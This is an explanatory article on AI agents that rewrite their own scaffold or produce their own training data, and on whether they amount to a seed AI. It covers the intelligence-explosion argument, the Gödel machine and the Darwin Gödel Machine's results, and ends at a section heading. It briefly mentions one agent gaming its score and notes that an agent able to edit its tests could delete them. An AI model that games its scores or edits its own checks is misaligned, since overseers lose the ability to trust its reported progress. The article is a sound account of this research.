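# AI agents that rewrite their own code or generate their own training data, and whether they amount to a seed AI

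## What an AI agent can change in itself

A self-improving AI agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that changes part of itself and keeps the changes that raise its score on some test. Researchers have built such agents since 2023, and in large numbers since 2025. Some rewrite the ordinary program code around the model, while others produce examples used to train the model further. They attract attention partly because they resemble a much older idea, the seed AI, which is a machine that understands and rewrites itself so that each improvement makes it better at the next. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether such a machine, developed within a single project, could outpace the rest of the world. How far today's agents bear on that argument depends on which of their parts they can change and which parts people keep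 fixed.

### The base model

An agent is built around a base model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. The network takes in a sequence of words and word fragments and gives a probability for each one that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The network's output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another.

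Training sets those numbers. A training program runs the network on an example, measures how badly the prediction missed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. With θ for all the weights together and L for the error, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small step size. A large model goes through a great many such steps before anyone uses it.

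When a finished model runs, which engineers call inference, its input text changes but θ does not. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional arrangement as "train-then-infer", in which developers optimize a model, freeze it and then put it to work. A frozen model can still correct a mistake during a task, because its own earlier words are part of its input, but the correction is lost when the conversation ends. Developers can also get better answers from a frozen model by spending more computation on each question, for instance by sampling ten answers and taking the most common one. The survey distinguishes this from changes to the state of the system. The two are easy to confuse in practice, since an agent that scores higher after ten rounds of self-modification may only be making more attempts per task.

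Developers can also train a finished model further. Fine-tuning uses a chosen set of examples smaller than the original training data, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't require ready-made answers. The model makes attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training program makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-reward attempts.

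Either method can use data that the model itself produced, which is called self-generated fine-tuning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by what the model contributes: worked examples, judgments (such as a score, a critique or a preference between two answers), or records of its actions in an environment and their results. In all three cases, the model usually supplies only the data, and a training program that people wrote uses it to update the weights.

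### The scaffold

A base model only outputs text. To fix a bug, it needs a program that shows it the files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and eventually stops. That program, together with its instructions and stored notes, is called the scaffold, or harness. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) cites the coding products Claude Code and Codex as evidence that this layer matters about as much as the raw model.

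Ren and colleagues write the whole agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ), with Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. Within the scaffold, p is the prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. Memory, m, includes the rules for storing and retrieving entries. T is the set of tools the model can call, such as a file search or a text editor. The remaining control logic, g, includes the order of steps and the safety limits. Ren and colleagues deliberately leave the temporary contents of a conversation out of A, so an agent that reasons for longer about one problem has not changed itself, in their sense, unless something persists after the task ends.

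A change to the scaffold Σ is usually an edit to a text file or a stored record. It takes effect at once, and a person can read it and undo it by restoring the old version. A change to the weights θ takes far more computation and affects the model's behaviour in general, and nobody can tell what it means by reading the numbers. Ren and colleagues draw roughly this contrast, but add that scaffold changes can fail in their own ways, such as through bad entries in memory that keep misleading the agent.

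Researchers have gradually opened up more of the scaffold to automatic revision. In Weng's ordering, they first optimized prompts, then structured context, workflows, the harness code as a whole, and finally the code of the optimizer that does the revising. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can improve agent harnesses, describes a similar shift from searching over prompts to rebuilding entire executable scaffolds. Weng thinks that near-term self-improvement is unlikely to start with a model directly rewriting its own weights. However, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) already revise the weights together with the harness and the task solutions in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*.

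### One round of a loop

The pair (θ, Σ) specifies what can change, but not what makes the changes or judges whether they are good. The process involves four roles. The solver does the tasks, the improver proposes changes to the system, the evaluator scores the changed version, and the selection rule determines which versions are kept as a basis for further changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses nearly the same division to analyze such systems. One model under one scaffold can act as the solver at one time and the improver at another.

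In an example with invented numbers, a coding agent attempts 100 programming tasks, each with automated tests, and solves 20. A control program then gives the agent the logs of its 80 failures, access to its own source code and an instruction to make one improvement. Many of the logs show the agent searching for a function by file name and never finding it, so the agent rewrites its file-search tool to look inside files as well. The edited agent solves 24 of the same 100 tasks. Because the score rose, the control program saves the new version and starts the next round from it.

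| Role | What filled it | Could the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | The base model and its scaffold, working on the tasks | The scaffold, yes; the weights, no |
| Improver | The same model and scaffold, with the failure logs and a different instruction | The scaffold, yes; the weights and the instruction, no |
| Evaluator | The automated tests, which people wrote | No |
| Selection rule | "Keep the new version if it solves more tasks", a line in the researchers' control program | No |

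This is partial self-modification, in which some parts of the system can change while the rest stay fixed. In the notation, the agent went from (θ, Σ₀) to (θ, Σ₁), and the two scaffolds differ in a single tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system of this kind, built around a frozen model. The system can edit its own agent code but not the procedure that picks which version to build on. One of its edits was about as simple as the invented one: it let the file editor view chosen lines and replace particular strings, where the old editor could only show or overwrite a whole file.

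In the invented loop, unlike in an ordinary optimizer, the solver and improver share a scaffold. In the second round, the agent will use the new tool to search its own source code. If better file search also leads to better edits, the loop has raised its own capacity to improve, which would be recursive self-improvement. A score of 24 can't show whether this has happened, because it is the number of tasks solved and doesn't measure the quality of the next edit. Chen, Zhu and Zheng make the general point that an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one.

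They also treat changes to the evaluator separately from changes to the solver or the improver. The example shows why. If the agent had been free to edit the tests, the easiest way to get from 20 to 100 would have been to delete them.

### Benchmarks and held-out tests

Researchers often test self-modifying coding agents on two published benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench gives an agent a repository of Python code and a description of a problem to fix, which may require edits to several files. Most results refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. Polyglot, used mainly by the developer of the coding tool Aider, covers C++, Rust, Python and other languages, and mostly asks for a solution from scratch in a single file. The score on either is the percentage of tasks solved. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench is so widely used that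 the training data of many models probably include it, whereas Polyglot is more obscure. A high SWE-bench score may therefore partly reflect memorized solutions. This matters less when the same frozen model powers both the old and the new version of an agent, but a new scaffold might still score higher just because it is better at getting the model to recall those solutions.

A more general difficulty concerns how a loop uses its tasks. In the invented example the same 100 tasks served to choose the edit and to supply the figure of 24. That makes 24 a development score, and development scores tend to flatter. The new search tool may happen to suit these particular repositories. The agent may also have been lucky, because a language model's output varies from run to run. If every task were an independent one-in-five chance, the number solved would scatter with a standard deviation of √(100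 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 tasks, so an unchanged agent could easily score 24 on a second try. (Real scores scatter somewhat less, since an agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others never.)

Repetition makes the problem worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what happens when every proposal is worthless and the loop accepts any whose development score beats the current best. They assume that the errors in the scores are random and independent. After 99 proposals, the loop has accepted 4.2 on average, and if the errors follow a bell curve, its reported score has risen by about 2.5 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 4 tasks from the example, the agent's score climbs from 20 solved tasks to about 30 without any real improvement. They describe the result as a reference point, not an upper or lower bound, because errors on a shared set of tasks are correlated, which can shrink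 the effect. But it shows that even a loop that improves nothing should be expected to produce a rising curve and a list of accepted edits.

A held-out test guards against this. Researchers run the initial and final agents on tasks that were not used to choose among versions, and in the worthless loop the expected gain on such a test is zero. If a team uses the held-out result to pick which of five final agents to publish, that result becomes partly a development score again. The tasks must also measure what the claim is about. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which successive changes passed their tests but the robot never accomplished the target task.

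### From 2023 to autumn 2026

One of the first systems of this kind was the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) of 2023, in which a language model revised the program it used to revise other programs. In 2024 researchers fine-tuned models on the models' own judgments of their answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine followed in 2025, as did SEAL, in which a model writes material for its own fine-tuning. Papers on the subject became much more common in 2026. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 173 records on the preprint server arXiv up to 17 October 2026 with the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Only 20 of them date from before 2026. Another 16 appeared in the first half of 2026, 13 in July, 18 in August, 51 in September and 55 in the first 17 days of October.

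Some of that growth surely reflects the phrase becoming more popular. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared their search results with 20 representative works on self-improvement from an earlier survey and found only 2 of them, so plenty of relevant research goes by other names. The phrase also covers very different things. Weng allows a narrow sense, in which a model rewrites its own weights, and a broad one, in which a model improves the training pipeline and deployment software and so helps produce a better successor. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses it for automated research applied to the research process itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, survey a range from systems that revise their own outputs to AI systems that conduct AI research. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a survey with the same main title, set a stricter standard.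 They require gains to strengthen the capacity to produce later gains, which repeated optimization alone does not establish. By that standard, an agent that goes from 20 solved tasks to 24 has so far shown only an optimization loop.

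## What theory says a seed AI must do

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones.

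This argument leaves open how large each step is. In a 2007 analysis of self-improving AI, J. S. Hall described a case with no intelligence explosion. Suppose people can build an AI exactly as capable as themselves. That AI could build another at the same level, and so could the next, without any of them exceeding the first. The ability to create an equal doesn't imply the ability to improve without limit. Good's machine avoids this example because it already surpasses its makers, but it may still be unable to design anything better than itself.

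### An improver that changes along with its work

Yudkowsky's seed AI starts out weaker than its programmers but can work on its own code. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, credits him with the term. He was already disputing another writer's use of it in *Re: AI*, a 1999 mailing-list message. His fullest early account, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, published as a book chapter in 2007), defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

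Self-understanding is the easiest requirement to overlook. A program that deleted lines of its own code at random and kept whatever raised its score would be modifying itself without understanding anything. Yudkowsky meant a system that can identify the purpose of a piece of its code. His example of a fairly early achievement was recognizing that two different implementations of the same data structure serve the same purpose, which he considered out of reach for the AI of 2002. Today's coding models routinely do this kind of thing. They can read a scaffold and explain what its file-search tool does, but they can't read their own weights in the same way, so an agent of the kind described earlier understands at most the scaffold in the pair (θ, Σ).

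Yudkowsky also separates an improver from the content it works on. Natural selection works on genes, and human brains work on culture. In both cases, existing content makes further content easier to acquire, so progress can speed up enormously while the improver stays roughly constant. He calls these processes weakly self-improving. He calls a process strongly self-improving if changes to the content also make the improver more intelligent, as in a seed AI. Accelerating progress is poor evidence of a seed AI, because human culture has accelerated for thousands of years with much the same brains.

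His blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, of 1 December 2008, divides the same idea into five levels. The lowest is the object level, a particular problem such as building a bridge. The next two are knowledge, such as how gravity works, and metaknowledge, such as the scientific method. The cognitive level is the brain's machinery, and the metacognitive level is whatever built that machinery, which for humans was natural selection. People have used science to improve their knowledge and used that knowledge to build better bridges, but they have not yet used it to redesign the brain. An AI would be improving itself recursively if it treated its own cognitive machinery as an object-level problem, for instance by writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and then ran on the result.

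An agent that repairs its file-search tool closes part of this loop, with its scaffold as the object-level problem. The base model, like the human brain, does most of the thinking and stays unchanged. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: Seed AI milestones*, quotes an exchange in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a similar distinction. Goertzel put in a separate category systems that change themselves only as a human brain does, without altering their basic ways of learning and storing knowledge.

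A program that can work on its own code doesn't necessarily improve much. An optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into faster machine code, can process its own source code. The result is a faster compiler that applies the same optimizations, so a second pass yields nothing new. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky places such compilers at the bottom of several scales of development, two of which are directly relevant to today's agents. The scales are separate, so a system can rank higher on one than on the other.

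| Epoch | Kind of self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| First | Fixed routines run until they find nothing more to change | The AI makes no design improvements |
| Second | Searching for changes takes exponentially more computing power for linear gains | The AI improves a few components; programmers do nearly everything |
| Third | The AI always has many small improvements in view, but only programmers open up new kinds | The AI does significant work; programmers supply the creativity |
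| Fourth | Some of the AI's own changes make it capable of new kinds of improvement | The AI and the programmers make the same kinds of change; the programmers are better at it or have more time |

Open-ended self-improvement, which could continue without programmers, would come after the fourth row. Yudkowsky expected a young seed AI to work on small parts of itself, using simple performance measures that programmers supplied. By his account, a system can be an early seed AI even if people wrote its tests. Whether a mature one would have to choose its own goal is a separate question. LessWrong's entry is stricter and requires the AI to rewrite its source code without human intervention, which would exclude any loop that people have to score or restart. Yudkowsky's version is more useful for judging experiments because it depends on how one change affects the next, which researchers can measure.

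### The Gödel machine

A seed AI needs a way to tell a good rewrite from a bad one. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most demanding answer, a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that it should. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to the system itself.

1. People write an initial program with two parts that share the computer's time. One part works on tasks and collects reward. The other is a proof searcher.
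2. People also supply axioms. These describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the machine may assume about its surroundings, how to count reward, and the complete text of the initial program. Because its own code is among the axioms, the machine can prove theorems about itself.
3. The proof searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and checks each proof line by line. It is looking for a theorem that a particular replacement program, if switched on now, will bring more expected reward than keeping the present code and continuing to search.
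4. When it finds such a theorem, the machine installs the replacement. The new code can alter anything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 includes the option of waiting, so a small improvement that would block a larger one later fails the test if the axioms are good enough to show this. The theorem also covers everything that follows from the rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites. In principle, the Gödel machine therefore evaluates an edit partly by how it affects the machine's ability to improve itself.

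In practice nobody can find the proofs. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some worthwhile rewrites may have no proof within the machine's axioms, so the machine will never make them. Search time is a more immediate obstacle, since it grows exponentially with the length of the program that writes the proof. If the shortest program that works is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates of that length, or roughly 10³⁰. At a billion a second, trying them all would take about 40 trillion years. For an agent built on a language model, the axioms would also have to describe billions of weights, and the agent would have to prove how those weights respond to a changed prompt on tasks that nobody has yet written down.

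The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from this design and replaces the proof with a benchmark score. This makes the system possible to build, but the test no longer covers later rewrites.

### When gains feed on themselves

Even a perfect test for good rewrites wouldn't settle whether they add up to an explosion. Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a system's ability by 10 points, and each gain makes possible a further gain r times as large. The gains are then 10, 10r, 10r² and so on. For any r other than 1, the total after n rounds is

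10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10/(1 − r).

| r | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | Levels off at 20 |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 | Levels off at 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 500 | Grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 33.1 | 159 | 11,639 | Accelerates |

The system in the top row improves itself recursively in the strict sense, because its second gain depends on its first, but it still stops at 20 points. LessWrong's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts a linear succession of improvements with exponentially growing ones, which arise once a system can improve its ability to improve itself. This contrast leaves out the cases in the top two rows. Getting better at self-improvement isn't enough for an explosion if the difficulty of the remaining improvements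 grows faster than the system's ability to make them.

The rows are hard to tell apart in a short experiment. After three rounds, the scores for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by 6 points. If each score scatters by 4 points from run to run, as in the earlier coding example, the difference between two scores scatters by about 5.7 points, almost as much as the scores differ. A benchmark also has a maximum score. An agent that starts with 20 of 100 tasks and improves at r = 1.1 would reach 100 in the seventh round, and its curve would then go flat regardless of r.

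According to a LessWrong wiki summary reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, the 2008 post claimed that a process applied to itself would either flatline or go "FOOM", with anything like human-scale progress extremely unlikely. The post later became part of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The claim looks right in the table, because r would have to be almost exactly 1 to give steady growth. But the table holds r constant, and real returns could change over time. If the nth gain equals 10/n, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. They shrink at every step, yet their total has no limit, reaching 52 points after 100 rounds and 75 after 1,000. The speed of the rounds also matters, since growth of 10% per round is ordinary for a business if a round takes a year but extraordinary if it takes an hour.

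Two later works give names to what r measures. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra ability that a system gets by spending the ability it already has on improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), breaks the rate of improvement into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

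Optimization power is the skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. r is above 1 when the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance rises from one round to the next. Suppose the system does all the work itself and its ability doubles, so that optimization power doubles. If recalcitrance also doubles, the next gain is the same size and r = 1. If recalcitrance triples, r falls to 2/3.

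Bostrom's formula also shows why a mostly human project accelerates so little. If people supply 90 of 100 units of effort and the system supplies 10, doubling the system's contribution raises the total only to 110, and a 10% rise in recalcitrance cancels the benefit. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky the idea that an AI starts to improve itself rapidly once it passes a threshold. This arithmetic has two thresholds, one where the system supplies most of the effort and another where r passes 1, and a system could cross either without the other.

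### The set of reachable changes

Nobody has measured r for a seed AI, so theorists have looked for reasons why it should rise or fall. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) analyzes the limits that computation places on recursive self-improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), which applies directly to coding agents, argues that self-revision has diminishing returns as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and that it can escape them only if the set keeps growing.

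The mathematics is short. Give every draft z of a program a quality V(z), and suppose that round t of revision raises the expected quality by at least ηₜ, a positive amount. If no draft can score above a ceiling B, the guaranteed gains can't add up to more than the room that was left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V(z₀)

If an agent keeps improving forever but its quality never passes a fixed ceiling, its gains must shrink towards zero. For example, an agent that starts at 0.20 under a ceiling of 0.80 can gain at most 0.60 in total, so it can gain 0.04 a round for at most 15 rounds. If every gain stays above some fixed positive minimum, quality grows without bound.

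The result depends on the ceiling more than on the changes. A fixed stock of edits doesn't imply a fixed set of results, since someone who can only type one character at a time can still write any program. The set has to mean the drafts that the agent can actually arrive at, and there has to be a best quality among them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a maximum carries most of the weight, and that a truly open-ended objective might not have one. They checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, which can't confirm that the assumptions fit real agents. (All three work at the software company OnCorps, and they disclose substantial AI assistance in drafting the paper.)

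They then ask whether the reachable set can grow while the model stays frozen. In their example, an agent writes a script that runs one test in isolation and keeps it for later rounds. The agent can now check patches it couldn't check before, even though its weights haven't changed. They assume, without testing it, that scaffold rewrites like this one can enlarge the reachable set. They also assume that for any weights W there is a ceiling V*(W) that no scaffold built by that model can exceed.

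The two assumptions allow a frozen-model agent to accelerate for a while but not forever. Its r could be above 1 for several rounds, as new tools make new repairs possible, but would later have to fall below 1. Going past V*(W) would require different weights or a different architecture. Nobody knows how high V*(W) is, so it is unclear how reassuring this limit should be. The second assumption is also harder to apply to an agent whose tools include a training program, because the agent could train a new model and build a scaffold around it.

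Running more copies wouldn't raise the ceiling either if the system only picks the best of their answers, because that answer still comes from one copy. A majority vote could do better, but only if the copies fail on different tasks. The paper tested 30 agents from one model family on 55 tasks, and most of the agents failed on each of 23 tasks.

The paper's evidence of levelling off is weaker than its theory. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 software issues. Over the later rounds, the mean gain in the best score so far fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. But the average includes tasks already solved, which cannot improve, and the unsolved ones are harder, so gains would shrink somewhat even without a fixed set. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed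 also fell from commit to commit, but it fell in the same pattern in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools. The agents were also revising answers to tasks, so none of this measures what happens when an agent revises its own scaffold over many rounds.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether scaffolds enlarge what a model can reach, but they haven't run it. The experiment would use the same model, tasks and number of rounds for four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. Coverage is a rough substitute for the reachable set. If the hypothesis is right, coverage should level off higher for scaffolds with more reach,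 and only the tool-writing agent's plateau could rise during a run. If coverage is the same for all four, these scaffolds don't enlarge what the model can reach.

### Five claims that experiments can test

The classical arguments combine several ideas that an experiment has to separate. Chen, Zhu and Zheng divide these arguments into five claims, each with its own standard of evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence needed | Can it hold with a fixed improver? |
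|---|---|---|---|
| Product gain | The final system does its tasks better than the initial one | Both systems on held-out tasks at the same evaluation budget, with an independent grader | Yes |
| Accumulation | Performance rises across the retained rounds | The score of each retained version on a fixed set of held-out tasks | Yes |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when run again from the same start | At least two complete reruns, with held-out results and their spread | Yes |
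| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting system at the same budget, with held-out tests of the results | No |
| Compounding | Improver gains themselves grow | The improver comparison repeated over many rounds, with the total cost | No |

The claims need not hold in any particular order. A loop can end with a reliable gain even if some of its rounds made things worse, which would be repeatability without accumulation. An improver can also get better during a run that shows no accumulating gains.

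Held-out tasks aren't enough to establish even product gain, which looks like the simplest claim to establish, if the grader has the same flaw as the judge that guided the loop. Suppose the loop's judge overrates long answers, and the answers grow longer until the overrating has risen by 10 points. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write λ for the degree to which the final grader shares the judge's bias. If λ = 0.5, the final test overstates the true gain by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average, however new the tasks are. Automated tests of behaviour can grade code without that bias, at least for the properties they check, but there is no equally convenient way to grade essays and research plans.

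To test whether a result is repeatable, researchers have to run the whole loop again. Testing one evolved agent ten times measures how much its score varies, but not whether a second run of the loop would produce an equally good agent.

A single run normally can't establish improver gain, because the improver and the system it works on change together. A later improver works on a system whose easy faults are already fixed, so the improvements it makes may shrink even if it has become more skilled. An unchanged improver may also make larger improvements because it has reached a version of the system that is easier to improve. A swap test separates these explanations by giving an earlier and a later improver the same starting system.

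An ordinary optimization loop can fully satisfy the first three claims and be very useful. Satisfying them would suggest that a seed AI's improvements are real, but it wouldn't distinguish the seed AI from such a loop. Improver gain would distinguish them, because Yudkowsky's definition requires changes that make the system better at producing further changes, though one successful comparison would only begin to show this.

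Compounding is a stronger requirement, and it applies more to the explosion than to the seed AI itself. Suppose that each improver gains one point more than its predecessor would from the same starting point, and that the system never becomes harder to improve. The gains are then 10, 11, 12 and so on, for a total of 1,725 points after 50 rounds. If the one-point advantage instead grows by 10% a round, the gains follow the r = 1.1 row of the earlier table and total 11,639. Both systems would have improver gain at every round, and their totals would differ by a tenth of a point after three rounds.

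## Demonstrations of agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Most agents that rewrite themselves are coding agents, since a scaffold is a program and they can use their skill at fixing programs on it. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds of edits to its own code, while the weights of its base model stayed frozen. This is strong evidence that it got better at fixing code. The evidence that it also got better at improving itself is weaker, and depends on how much fixing other people's code has in common with improving its own.

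### From separate designers to agents that edit themselves

Some earlier systems separated the improver from the agents it improved. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed "meta-agent" writes the code of new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to design the next ones. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) doesn't count ADAS as self-improving, because the meta-agent itself never improves. In 2023, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) let an improver revise itself, but the improver was still separate from the programs that did the tasks.

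Gödel Agent (2024) put both roles into one program. As *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes it, the program reads its current algorithm, measures how well it performs, changes its code and then calls itself again. It changes the code with "monkey patches", which replace functions while the program is running.

Robeyns and colleagues applied the idea to a full coding agent, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which can edit all of its Python code, including its prompts. It aims to become cheaper and faster as well as score higher. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues classify this approach as hill climbing and imitate it in their own experiments with a version that always builds on the best agent so far. Hill climbing can get stuck because it drops any edit that lowers the score, even one that would make a much better edit possible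 later.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM avoids this problem by keeping its weaker agents too. It starts from a deliberately simple agent with one prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing, creating or overwriting whole files. A control program that the researchers wrote then repeats five steps.

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, but any agent that still fails some tasks has at least a small one.
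2. It sends the parent's code and the log of a failed task to a separate model, OpenAI's o1. That model diagnoses the failure and writes up one general improvement as a GitHub issue, the kind of problem report that programmers file on a code-hosting site.
3. The parent receives this issue as an ordinary coding task, with its own code as the repository, and makes the change. The result is a child agent.
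4. The program tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. A child that passes goes on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. The program discards the others.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight w:

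w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor rises with the agent's score, and the second falls as it has more of these children. An agent that solves half its tasks starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth starts with 0.047. Once the better agent has nine such children, its weight drops to 0.05, so the program picks the two almost equally often if the weaker agent still has none.

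Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) made the edits in both main experiments and also solved the SWE-bench tasks. The Polyglot experiment used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks because it was faster and had looser usage limits. Editing and solving in that experiment therefore used the same scaffold with different base models.

The diagnosis step could in principle leak answers to the agent, because the o1 model sees the failed task's hidden tests. But o1 is instructed to propose changes that would help with any repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded solutions when they inspected the logs and edits. One agent did game its score in a separate experiment with a different objective.

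### What the agent changed

Six edits separate the starting agent from the best one on SWE-bench. Two of them gave the file tool its line-by-line viewing and string replacement. The other four changed how the agent goes about a task:

- If the agent's patch, its proposed set of code changes, is empty or touches only test files, the agent tries again.
- When the conversation becomes too long for the model, an extra model call summarizes the older messages and work continues from the summary.
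- The agent makes up to three attempts at each task, runs existing tests on each valid patch and submits the one that does best. A model call settles ties.
- Each new attempt starts with the earlier patches and their test results in view.

These are sensible features that an experienced programmer might well have added. The researchers had already supplied hints or code for some of them. The original file tool's description listed its inability to view or edit part of a file as a limitation, and the code already imported helper functions for scoring test reports and breaking ties between patches. The agent had to connect those functions to its main routine but didn't have to write them. Part of the final agent's higher score may also come from extra computation, since it can make three attempts at a task where the original made one.

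How an agent implements an idea can greatly affect its score. Two agents in the same run each received a suggestion to make file editing more precise. One kept the old overwrite command, added modes for editing by line or by piece of text, and scored 23.3%. The other replaced the command with string replacement and scored 40.5%. The first agent's new tool also refused edits that changed a file's first or last three lines too much, which could block a new import at the top of a file. The editing tools may not explain the whole gap, because the second agent had already inherited the line-by-line viewer. Still, it would have been hard to predict from the two suggestions which agent would do better, which is a reason to test edits instead of relying on their descriptions.

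### The scores and what produced them

The best agent's score of 50.0% comes from 200 SWE-bench tasks, all from three Python projects: the web framework Django, the documentation tool Sphinx and the astronomy library Astropy. OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, the best open-source system whose results the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025, scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same base model. The DGM had therefore roughly matched hand-designed open-source systems, though closed commercial systems were still ahead.

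These are development scores, since the same tasks guided the search, but luck can't explain a gain of 30 points. By Chen, Zhu and Zheng's calculation, about 100 worthless proposals would raise the score through luck by only about 7 points on 200 tasks with a true success rate of 20%.

The Polyglot result shows the inflation more directly. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller. The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks. If the agent solved 38% of those again, it solved about 29% of the other 175, roughly double the starting rate.

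Zhang and colleagues ran the whole Polyglot search three times. The final scores averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is good evidence that the loop reliably produces gains, although the scores again come from development tasks.

They also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed.

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | Which agent it edits | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
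|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The chosen parent | Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-improvement | Always the starting agent | Any agent in the archive, by weight | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The chosen parent | Always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to the seed AI question. Its improver stays fixed, as in ADAS, but the score still rises by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. More than half of the gain therefore doesn't require recursion. The remaining 11 and 10 points could come from a better improver. The full system also produced more agents that could edit code, about 41 of 80 compared with 26 of 80 with the fixed improver.

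Other explanations are possible. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without self-improvement cost about $10,000, so the comparison did not control for spending. Zhang and colleagues report the spread between repeated runs only for the full DGM on Polyglot, so it is hard to know how much the weaker versions would vary. The two improvers also worked on different archives, which became less alike as the runs went on, so this was not a swap test.

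The evidence that the archive helps is clearer. Without it, the Polyglot score didn't rise, because a bad edit becomes the starting point for every later edit. In the full SWE-bench run, two of the edits that led to the best agent lowered the score at first, so hill climbing would have rejected them.

### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

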